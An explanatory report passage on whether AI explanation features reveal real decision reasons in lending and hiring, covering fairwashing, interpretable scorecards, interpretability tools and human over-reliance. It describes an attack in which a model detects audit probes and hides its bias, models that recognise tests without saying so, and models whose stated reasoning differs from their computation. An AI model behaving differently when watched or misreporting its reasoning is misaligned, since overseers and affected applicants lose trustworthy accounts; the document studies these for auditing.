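All these results show what a company could do. The researchers built the manipulated systems themselves, mostly on small public datasets, and did not catch a lender or an employer doing the same. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, describes fairwashing as a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations, not just an unusual attack. That may be right, but we can't infer from it how often fairwashing happens.

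Facebook has a button that tells users why they are seeing an advertisement. According to Le Merrer and Trédan, Andreou and colleagues studied these explanations and found that they are "incomplete and can be misleading". They suspected that a malicious company could use this incompleteness to hide its true reasons. The finding shows that Facebook gave users misleading explanations, but not that it intended to deceive them.

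Selecting among true explanations is probably the most likely of these methods to be used in practice. Slack and colleagues' attack requires someone to build a detector and leave it in the code, whereas an employee who runs the software ten times and keeps the result that "looks most sensible" may not think of it as manipulation. Selection is also hard to detect, so finding few cases would be weak evidence that companies are honest.

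### Fixing the method in advance

Hinns and colleagues conclude that it is better to remove the company's choices beforehand than to look for signs of manipulation afterwards. They recommend that companies disclose every setting, all seeds and the amount of computation, measured in search steps rather than minutes because the same running time gives different results on different computers. If the method needs randomness, they recommend that a policy name the seeds in advance or require an average over many. They also recommend that auditors rerun the procedure with other seeds to see how much the explanations change. For fields such as banking, they want common standards for the scoring rule, the method and the types of model.

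If a regulator had told Bob to use a particular method, a particular seed and the fewest changes, he would have had to tell Alice about gender. If he hadn't, anyone who reran the procedure could have caught him. Such a rule works because someone other than Bob made those choices before he saw any results.

It wouldn't remove every choice, because Bob could still train several models of similar accuracy and deploy the one with the most convenient explanations. Publishing the method in advance would also help a company that wanted to build an attack like the one by Slack and colleagues, which targets a known method. An auditor could respond by specifying the method for letters to applicants and keeping her own tests secret. Bordt and colleagues go further and advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly.

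### Explanations from recorded decisions

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, propose a method that never sends the model any artificial profiles. It uses only real inputs and the outputs that the model gave for them. From these, it learns a function fⱼ for each feature j, so that the sum predicts the model's output C(x) as well as possible, whichever set J of features is known:

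C(x) ≈ F( G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) ), summed over the features in J

G is the estimate for a person before anything is known about them. F leaves the sum unchanged when the output is a numerical score and converts it into a probability when the output is a yes or no. The importance of a feature is fⱼ, which is how much learning that feature should change the prediction.

Rule of Thumb gives the detector in Slack and colleagues' attack no artificial profiles to recognise, so the harmless model does not affect the explanation. Rawal and colleagues recreated the attack in ten experiments on credit and criminal justice data. Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden race or gender feature first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six. SHAP and LIME exceeded 5% only once.

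An auditor could run this method on the bank's past decisions without access to the model, but she would need to be sure that the bank had handed over all of them. The method's developers ran the published tests, which cover one type of attack. Rule of Thumb also does not address cherry-picked counterfactuals, which are a different kind of explanation.

Rule of Thumb's numbers also need careful reading, because they measure how well a fact predicts the output. As with observational SHAP, a fact the model never uses can look important if it is correlated with one the model does use. A fact the model uses can also look unimportant. For Model B, the invented lender that refuses people with both risk factors or neither, Rule of Thumb would give both factors an importance of zero, because neither factor alone helps predict the decision.

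## How does interpretability differ from what these products show?

Interpretability starts from the model itself. Anyone who can look at Model B, the invented lender that refuses people with both risk factors or neither, can see what is wrong with it without an explanation method, because its whole calculation is a table with four rows. Some researchers build models simple enough for a person to read, while others take a large neural network as it is and try to work out what its internal numbers do.

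### A credit score on one page

The invented scorecard behind the applicant's reason codes had four items. With points for every possible answer, the complete model looks like this:

| Item | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Existing debt as a share of yearly income | Under 10%: 180; 10% to under 25%: 155; 25% to under 40%: 130; 40% to under 60%: 92; 60% or more: 45 |
| Time in current job | Under 6 months: 20; 6 to 11 months: 40; 1 to 4 years: 65; 5 years or more: 90 |
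| Length of credit history | Under 2 years: 60; 2 to 6 years: 125; 7 to 14 years: 165; 15 years or more: 200 |
| Missed payments | None: 340; one: 326; two or three: 240; four or more: 110 |

The bank adds up the four numbers and lends to anyone with 620 or more. The applicant scored 583. On the bank's figures, her debts were 53.5% of her income (92 points), she had been in her job for eight months (40), her credit history went back five years (125) and she had missed one payment (326).

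If the scoring model used the same wrong debt total as the agent, an auditor can recalculate the score by hand. The applicant's real debts of 12,400 euros are 31% of her income, so she earns 130 points instead of 92, which raises her score to 621. By the score alone, she should have got the loan. The trace could show that the debt figure was wrong, but only the scorecard shows how the error changed her score.

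The bank also uses this table to score other people, so two people with the same four answers always get the same score. The auditor can spot oddities, such as the 38 points that people lose when their debts reach 40% of their income. A readable model can still be unfair. For example, points for time in the current job may count against people who changed jobs after parental leave, but the auditor can see that item and measure its effect on the bank's past applicants.

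### Generalised additive models

A scorecard gives everyone in a band the same points. A generalised additive model can replace the bands with curves, one for each input:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and fⱼ is the curve for input j. To score an applicant, you read the height of each curve at her value for that input and add the heights to β₀. *DNAMite* (2024) calls a model a "glass box" if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. An additive model like this one with 20 inputs needs 20 plots.

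The plain version can't represent Model B, where the effect of high debt depends on the person's time in the job. Modellers can add terms for pairs of inputs:

f(x) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Software can draw each pair term as a coloured map. For Model B, the map would be a grid of four squares, with 20 points in the "both" square and 20 in the "neither" square. A loan officer who saw 20 refusal points for people with no risk factors would question them immediately, whereas Model B's SHAP chart for an applicant with both factors looked ordinary.

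The best-known software for such models is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which learns each curve from many small decision trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) announced its release in a free Microsoft package and claimed that it can be as accurate as many black-box models.

### Rudin's argument and the dispute over accuracy

That claim matters because Cynthia Rudin argued, in the title of her 2019 article, that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her central point is that an explanation which matched a model in every case would be the model itself. So any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and a refused applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, summarises her wider complaint that post-hoc explanations are unstable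 and often unfaithful, and provide no formal guarantee of accountability.

Rudin also disputed the usual defence of black boxes, that companies would lose accuracy without them. She held that for tables with meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments, a careful modeller can often build an interpretable model that is about as accurate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites supporting evidence from more than 15 years earlier, a comparison by Hand in which simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

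TabArena is a public leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables, and *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces a version with 99 methods and 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means a method should win ten times for every loss, and that a standard random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) gets 1,000. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, averaged over the datasets.

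| Method | Elo | Best method's error was lower by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular, the leader | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, standard settings | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned and combined | 988 | 33.8% |

At these ratings, LightGBM, a popular program that adds up many decision trees, should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets. But Elo is based on how often a method wins, not by how much. The two are fairly close in the last column, so the EBM loses often but, on average, not by much. The Elo gap is also smaller on the 38 classification datasets, which are more like lending decisions. There the EBM is rated 1,302 and LightGBM 1,416.

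The gap to the leader, Kumo-Tabular, is much larger, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM about 98% of the time. It is one of a new group of foundation models for tables, which are large networks trained in advance and reused for many prediction tasks. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the leaderboard, the top method was 37 points ahead of LightGBM, and the lead is now 547. The change is approximate because the two versions of the leaderboard compare different sets of methods, but Rudin's claim about accuracy was easier to defend against the black boxes of 2019 than against these foundation models.

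An average over 51 datasets may not hold for one lender. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM that screened for heart disease scored 0.8430 out of 1. Two tree-based programs scored 0.8430 and 0.8439, and a foundation model scored 0.8440. The foundation model took about 19 minutes of computation for 88,413 people, and the EBM took a tenth of a second. Target leakage, in which an input gives away the answer, affected the reported accuracy more than the choice of model did.

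*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) suggests why results differ so much. Additive models lose accuracy where many inputs interact at once, but they stay competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. A bank can check which applies by training an additive model and a less readable one on its own data, and an auditor can ask to see the comparison. If the bank gave up the readable model for a gain of 0.001, the auditor would have reason to ask why. Training time can also count against readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models as sparse as possible took significantly longer to train.

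### When a glass box is hard to read

An additive model that is readable in principle may still be hard to interpret in practice. Koike argues in *BAM* (2026) that the surfaces EBMs and similar programs learn for pairs of features are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike instead restricts every surface to a simple hill shape. On six datasets, the restricted model performed about as well as ordinary additive models and nearly as well as those with unrestricted pairs. *FlagGAM* (2026) takes a related approach and builds additive models from rules.

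The number of inputs is another obstacle. Twenty inputs form 190 possible pairs, and 300 form 44,850. Software normally keeps only a small selection of them, but an auditor still needs weeks to read 300 curves and 50 surfaces.

Opaque inputs are harder to deal with. If the bank replaced "missed payments" in its scorecard with "external risk score, up to 340 points", the table would still fit on a page and anyone could still add up the points, but most of the decision would happen inside another company's model. The same would be true if a language model read the letter about the applicant's employment gap and entered "job stability: low".

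Rudin's advice is hardest to follow for language tasks. Nobody can write a one-page table for interpreting letters, and Leonelli observes that a decision tree cannot replace a language model. He proposes using a language model to extract facts from the documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, to reason from them. Experts specify the network in advance, so someone who disagrees with a decision can point to the link she disputes. Leonelli reports no experimental results, and he describes the step from language to variables as the most uncertain part of the proposal.

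A bank could adopt a modest version of this idea by having the agent fill in the four answers on the scorecard, with a quotation from the file for each, and letting the scorecard produce the score. The auditor could then check each answer against its document and add up the score herself. The language model might still misread a letter, but its mistake would be a wrong entry on the scorecard rather than part of an unexplained judgement.

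### Pega's transparency score

Pega (2017) turned the difference between readable and opaque models into a setting called the "T-Switch", which it launched as the industry's first control of its kind. A data scientist sets minimum scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and the switch enforces them by marking every type of model as compliant or non-compliant for each business purpose.

This is a reasonable way to enforce a company's own rule. In its launch announcement, Pega contrasted loan offers from regulated financial institutions, which may need highly transparent models, with the low-risk task of finding images that have outdated branding.

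But Pega assigns the score to a type of model. Decision trees get a high score whether they have 8 leaves or 8,000, although only the smaller tree is readable. Pega can also be generous in justifying a score. Its current training material calls its own adaptive Bayesian models "highly transparent" because they include monitoring, reporting and explanations of the likelihoods they calculate. These features are built around the model and aren't part of how it works. By the same reasoning, a vendor could make a neural network more transparent by adding a dashboard.

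"Compliant" here means compliant with the bank's own policy. At the launch, Pega's vice president Rob Walker claimed that the switch "ensures organizations maintain compliance" while they use AI, but a filter on model types can't ensure that. An auditor can use the settings to check whether the bank followed its policy on the day of a decision. If the bank's scorecard were rated 5, she could probably read it, but she would still have to do so to find out why the applicant got 583 points.

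### How attribution graphs work

No scorecard can replace the language model behind the lending agent, so an auditor who wants to know what that model computed needs mechanistic interpretability. One of the most detailed demonstrations comes from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, with a tool called an attribution graph. A graph shows some of the steps between one prompt and one word of the answer. The researchers build it as follows:

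1. They train a "replacement model". A single neuron in a language model usually does several unrelated jobs, so they substitute "features", most of which are inactive at any moment and many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes this part of the method.
2. They run the prompt. Wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original model's, they add an "error node" to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much the graph leaves out.
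3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the final word up or down. Features become the points of the graph and these influences become its arrows.
4. They remove weak points and arrows, then group and label the remaining features by hand, after looking at texts that activate each one.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

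The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, not Claude. In one test, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude's output was "Sacramento".

### Adding 36 and 59

The addition example shows how far a model's own account can differ from its computation. For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "a sum near 92". The other found the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table to turn "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". The two results combined to give 95.

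The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It described the school method, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph for this conversation had the same features as before and no sign of that method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts but learned to do addition through a separate process.

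Claude's explanation describes a valid way to add 36 and 59, so anyone who checked it line by line would find no errors, even though the model did not add the numbers that way.

One of the medical examples is closer to a business decision. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper right abdomen, and asked Claude which other symptom to check. Its answer was visual disturbances. The graph linked the symptoms to this answer through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. In another medical case, they couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two likely diagnoses.

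Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they estimate that they captured only a small fraction of what the model did. The graphs also don't explain how the model moves information between words, because the replacement model copies that part from the original.

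They warn against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits. It may find a problem by luck, but there is a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the important computation, so an audit that found nothing would be weak evidence that the model was safe. The method is also slow: when a graph is readable, a trained person usually understands it overall within one or two hours, and the follow-up experiments can take longer. A bank whose agent handles 2,000 applications a day couldn't do this routinely, though an auditor might try it on a few disputed refusals.

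### Reading words the model never wrote

A newer method from Anthropic is quicker to use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find out which concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, even if it never does. At every layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers, h, for each word it has read. The researchers calculated how a small change in h would alter the model's later output, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. The averages form a grid of numbers, J, for each layer, which they use like this:

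lens(h) = softmax( W × norm( J × h ) )

W is the model's table for turning its last layer into scores for words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This ranks the words that h tends to make the model output. Gurnee and colleagues call the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and the part of the model's internal activity that it picks out the "J-space". They compare the J-space to a neuroscience theory in which a "global workspace" makes a small selection of the brain's activity available to many processes at once.

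When asked to count to five, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only the numbers, while the lens showed "halfway" and "done". In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise a test but didn't mention it. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

This would help an auditor examine the lending agent. If "pregnancy" ranked high while the agent was reading the letter about the employment gap, she would have a lead that was in neither the trace nor the half page. The ranking would show that the concept was active, but not that it affected the recommendation. To test for an effect, she would have to suppress the concept and rerun the case.

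If nothing suspicious appeared, she could conclude much less. Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens captures the workspace only approximately. In its basic form, it finds concepts that fit into a single token, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. According to Anthropic, the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, such as recalling simple facts. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses an experiment in which a model seemed to use the same fact through two routes, one for automatic language processing and one for explicit report. The intervention disrupted only the route for report. A prejudice that worked through the automatic route might never show up in the lens.

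### A hiring bias missing from the written reasons

The most relevant experiment for auditing decisions about people concerns hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to invite candidates for an interview. They used real résumés from IT workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

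The instructions seemed to work in a simple test, where bias was close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% in interview rates. Across all settings, the average gaps reached 12%. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even when the researchers removed every phrase about diversity from Meta's description.

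Asking for written reasoning before the decision removed the bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the prompt told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. As in the hint tests, the models gave other reasons. The same was true of Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, for all 63 résumés where changing the name changed its decision.

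The researchers then tried to remove the bias inside the model. They ran a separate set of invented scenarios and averaged the model's internal numbers for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u that tracked race, and they found another for gender. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. During each decision, they changed every list of internal numbers v to:

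v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction. Suppose its average is 4 for one group and 2 for the other, so b is 3. The edit sets the value to 3 for every résumé, whether it was 3.8 or 2.1 before. The rest of v stays the same, so the model keeps the information it took from the résumé about skills and experience.

The edit reduced every gap to below 2.5%, and most to below 1%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families, because the edit requires changing a model's internal values while it runs.

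They found the bias by submitting pairs of résumés and comparing the answers, without looking inside any model. The internal method added evidence about the cause. In another experiment, they removed the names and mentioned membership of an alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The models could have been reacting to race or to something else about the universities. But the edit for race, which the researchers had built from other data, sharply reduced this gap too, so race was probably a large part of the cause.

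An auditor could use the same approach on a single case by rerunning the loan application with the agent's gender direction neutralised and checking whether the refusal becomes an approval. She would also need to try unrelated edits of the same size, because disturbing a model's internal numbers may change a close decision even when the edit has nothing to do with gender.

The study covers only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description. The commercial models it tested are now old, and current models may have different or weaker biases. The results still show that an employer can't rule out bias by instructing a model to avoid it and reading a page of neutral reasons from the model.

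### Who can use these methods

All of this requires access that most business customers don't have:

| Method | What the auditor needs | With a hosted model | With a model on the bank's own servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paired test cases | To submit altered inputs and read the answers | Possible | Possible |
| Attribution graph | The model's parameters, its internal numbers for the case, and a trained replacement model | Only the provider | Possible, with a great deal of work |
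| J-lens | The parameters once, then the internal numbers for each case | Only the provider | Possible |
| Editing a direction | To change the internal numbers while the model runs | Only the provider | Possible |

A bank whose agent runs on a hosted GPT or Claude model receives text, so it cannot run the lens itself. It could ask the provider to run the lens on a disputed case but would have to take the provider's word for the result. A bank that cares about interpretability therefore has a reason to use a downloadable model, even one that is slightly worse at reading documents.

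Interpretability has also become a business. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which applies Anthropic's method to a case where researchers already know the answer. The Hugging Face article reproduces a small J-lens example on an open model, and the website Neuronpedia offers J-lens readings for open models. This work lets people outside Anthropic examine the methods, but it doesn't show that a paid service can find the reason behind a lending or hiring decision.

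A bank could test such a service before buying it. It could prepare 50 copies of its agent, give 25 of them a hidden instruction to penalise gaps in employment, and ask the service to identify those 25 from the internal numbers alone. Guessing would get about half of them right.

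## Do people who see an explanation catch wrong decisions?

In the loan case, the officer who confirmed the refusal was the last person who could have noticed that the agent had counted a repaid car loan as debt. Companies often present such reviewers as a safeguard, and some laws require them, but they protect applicants only if they notice errors. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and comparing those who see an explanation with those who don't.

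Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. If the agent makes 20 wrong recommendations and the officer confirms 12 of them, his over-reliance is 60%. Rejecting correct recommendations matters too, since an officer who overruled every recommendation would have no over-reliance but would also reject all the correct ones.

### More agreement, whether the advice is right or wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI was more accurate than the people in several early experiments that seemed to show explanations improve decisions. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores. In one of these experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

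For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Other groups also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

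On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw its highlighted words, 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a researcher had prepared them by hand.

These averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

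Participants in this study also learned after each review whether they had been right. A loan officer rarely gets such feedback on refusals, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Seeing how the model works

A readable model might help people more than a highlighted phrase. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested such a model with 3,800 people, who used it to estimate apartment prices. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its simple additive formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

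People who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at guessing what the model would predict. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Three more experiments helped to explain why:

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the price |
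| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

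Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The warning drew their attention back to it, and in the third experiment they had already looked at it properly. The participants were laypeople using one model, so loan officers may behave differently.

This complicates the case for readable models, but they can still be useful for audits. An auditor who has an afternoon to review one complaint can recalculate the score from a one-page scorecard, but an officer who sees the same scorecard beside every file might focus on the points and miss something unusual in the file.

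Experts can also misread the displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model, a dataset with planted faults, and charts from either SHAP or an additive model. For one fault, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the model's predictions at that age. Four of the 11 identified the problem. Only one noticed that the employer categories "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were duplicates. Ten realised, when asked directly, that data from 1994 might not suit a model for today.

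Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a printed tutorial. Some were still inclined to deploy the model after seeing nonsensical explanations that the researchers had manipulated. More experienced data scientists were less often inclined to do so. Nobody worked without charts, so the study can't show whether the charts made people worse at finding faults. It does show that even a specialist can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct chart. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies, of practitioners and lay users, in which such tools did not work as intended.

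### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

Language models can write a plausible argument for almost any answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate their trust in AI answers from 1 to 7 and say what it was based on. The answers were to 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, business and law. Ten were right and 30 were wrong, and each came with a supporting explanation written by a language model.

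In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, their average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47. They could tell right answers from wrong ones better, but mainly because they trusted the right answers more. They trusted wrong answers about as much as people who relied on the explanation did.

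People trusted wrong answers about a point less on easy questions than on hard ones. Citations and statistics were the most consistently persuasive types of evidence, and a neutral tone was generally more persuasive than flattery or sympathy. The most convincing wrong explanations therefore read like ordinary expert reports, the same style a vendor would want for its agent's recommendations.

The experiment probably overstates the danger in everyday use. Fan and colleagues removed the explanations that a language model had judged least trustworthy, so participants saw the more persuasive ones. Participants also only rated their trust and didn't make decisions with consequences. Because every answer came with an explanation, we can't tell how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without one.

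Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include a group without explanations. They gave 125 high school graduates answers to difficult science and maths problems from an entrance exam, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
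| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table only partly supports this, since the full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw arguments both for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, but they still accepted nearly half of them. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so this group accepted about seven fewer than the group without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

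The participants were also poor judges of which text explained the AI's answer. A different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, yet they rated it as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. If a bank asked its officers which explanations they found most helpful, it might choose the ones least connected to the decision.

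In a small survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users said they reviewed chains of thought sometimes or often. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues found that readers spotted some types of error more often than others. They showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a short scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. In most cases, they had planted an error in the reasoning. Workers reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the texts that had none.

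Confident wording made the workers less likely to report an error, though it had no clear effect on how much they agreed with the verdict. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common fault in untampered reasoning from six models. The survey asked each worker whether the reasoning contained an error, so they knew to look for one. Nobody asks the loan officer that question, and the half page leaves out the score, an omission of the kind that readers miss most.

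### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose, often without thinking about it, between checking the AI's advice and accepting it. Checking takes effort, and an explanation encourages it only if it reduces that effort. In many earlier experiments, the explanations didn't. For example, people who had to answer questions about a passage needed about as much effort to read the AI's explanation as to read the passage.

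In five studies, 731 people had to find the correct exit from a maze. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance only on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, and not on small or medium ones, because tracing a line through a large maze was much easier than solving it. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same route but didn't reduce over-reliance compared with showing no explanation, probably because people had to transfer each step to the maze themselves.

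In an exploratory test, the line turned blue where it crossed the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. In another study, over-reliance fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. Loan officers whose bank rewards them for the number of files they close are therefore likely to check less, whatever explanation they see.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews earlier experiments and reaches a similar conclusion. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer, and that spelling out the AI's reasoning doesn't do this by itself. They add that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify. The maze is unusually easy to check because a wrong route always crosses a wall, whereas a wrong loan recommendation may contain no visible error.

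### The loan officer's screen

The agent's half page has the same drawback as the written directions. To check the figure of 21,400 euros, the officer has to find the debts in the file and add them up. If that takes ten minutes and he handles 40 files a day, checking the debt total in each would take nearly seven hours. If he could instead click on the figure to see the three debts, with the amount and status of each, the check would take half a minute, or 20 minutes a day, and he would see the word "repaid" next to the car loan. The software could also highlight any repaid loan in the total, like the blue line in the maze.

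Some direct evidence supports showing sources. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. This seems to conflict with the finding by Fan and colleagues that citations made wrong answers more convincing. A likely reason is that a citation in the text makes an answer seem more authoritative even if nobody looks it up, while readers who open a source can benefit from it. A product should therefore link each figure to the exact record, and a bank could log how often its officers open those links to see whether they check anything.

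Links don't help with facts that the agent left out, but the screen could list the documents in the file that the agent never opened or didn't use. Based on the apartment experiments, it may also help to flag unusual applications and have the officer write down his own view before he sees the recommendation. Writing down a view first takes time and may reduce accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which forcing people to think before they saw the AI's explanation made them less likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

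With all of this in place, the officer could have caught the wrong debt total, but he couldn't have checked whether debt was really the agent's main reason. He also couldn't have verified the forecast behind the decision, because on the day of the application nobody could yet know whether the applicant would repay the loan.

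## What must a company explain by law, and can these features supply it?

The bank's letter gave the applicant two reasons for refusing her, but nobody at the bank could have confirmed that the agent had based its decision on them. Whether the letter meets the bank's legal duties depends on where she lives. EU law gives people rights over automated decisions and is adding duties for high-risk AI systems. US law has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusals since the 1970s, but it generally lets employers reject job applicants without explanation.

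### When the GDPR applies

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

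The bank would probably reply that its decision wasn't solely automated, because a loan officer confirmed it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar argument in the SCHUFA case, named after Germany's best-known credit agency. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the German court had said that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

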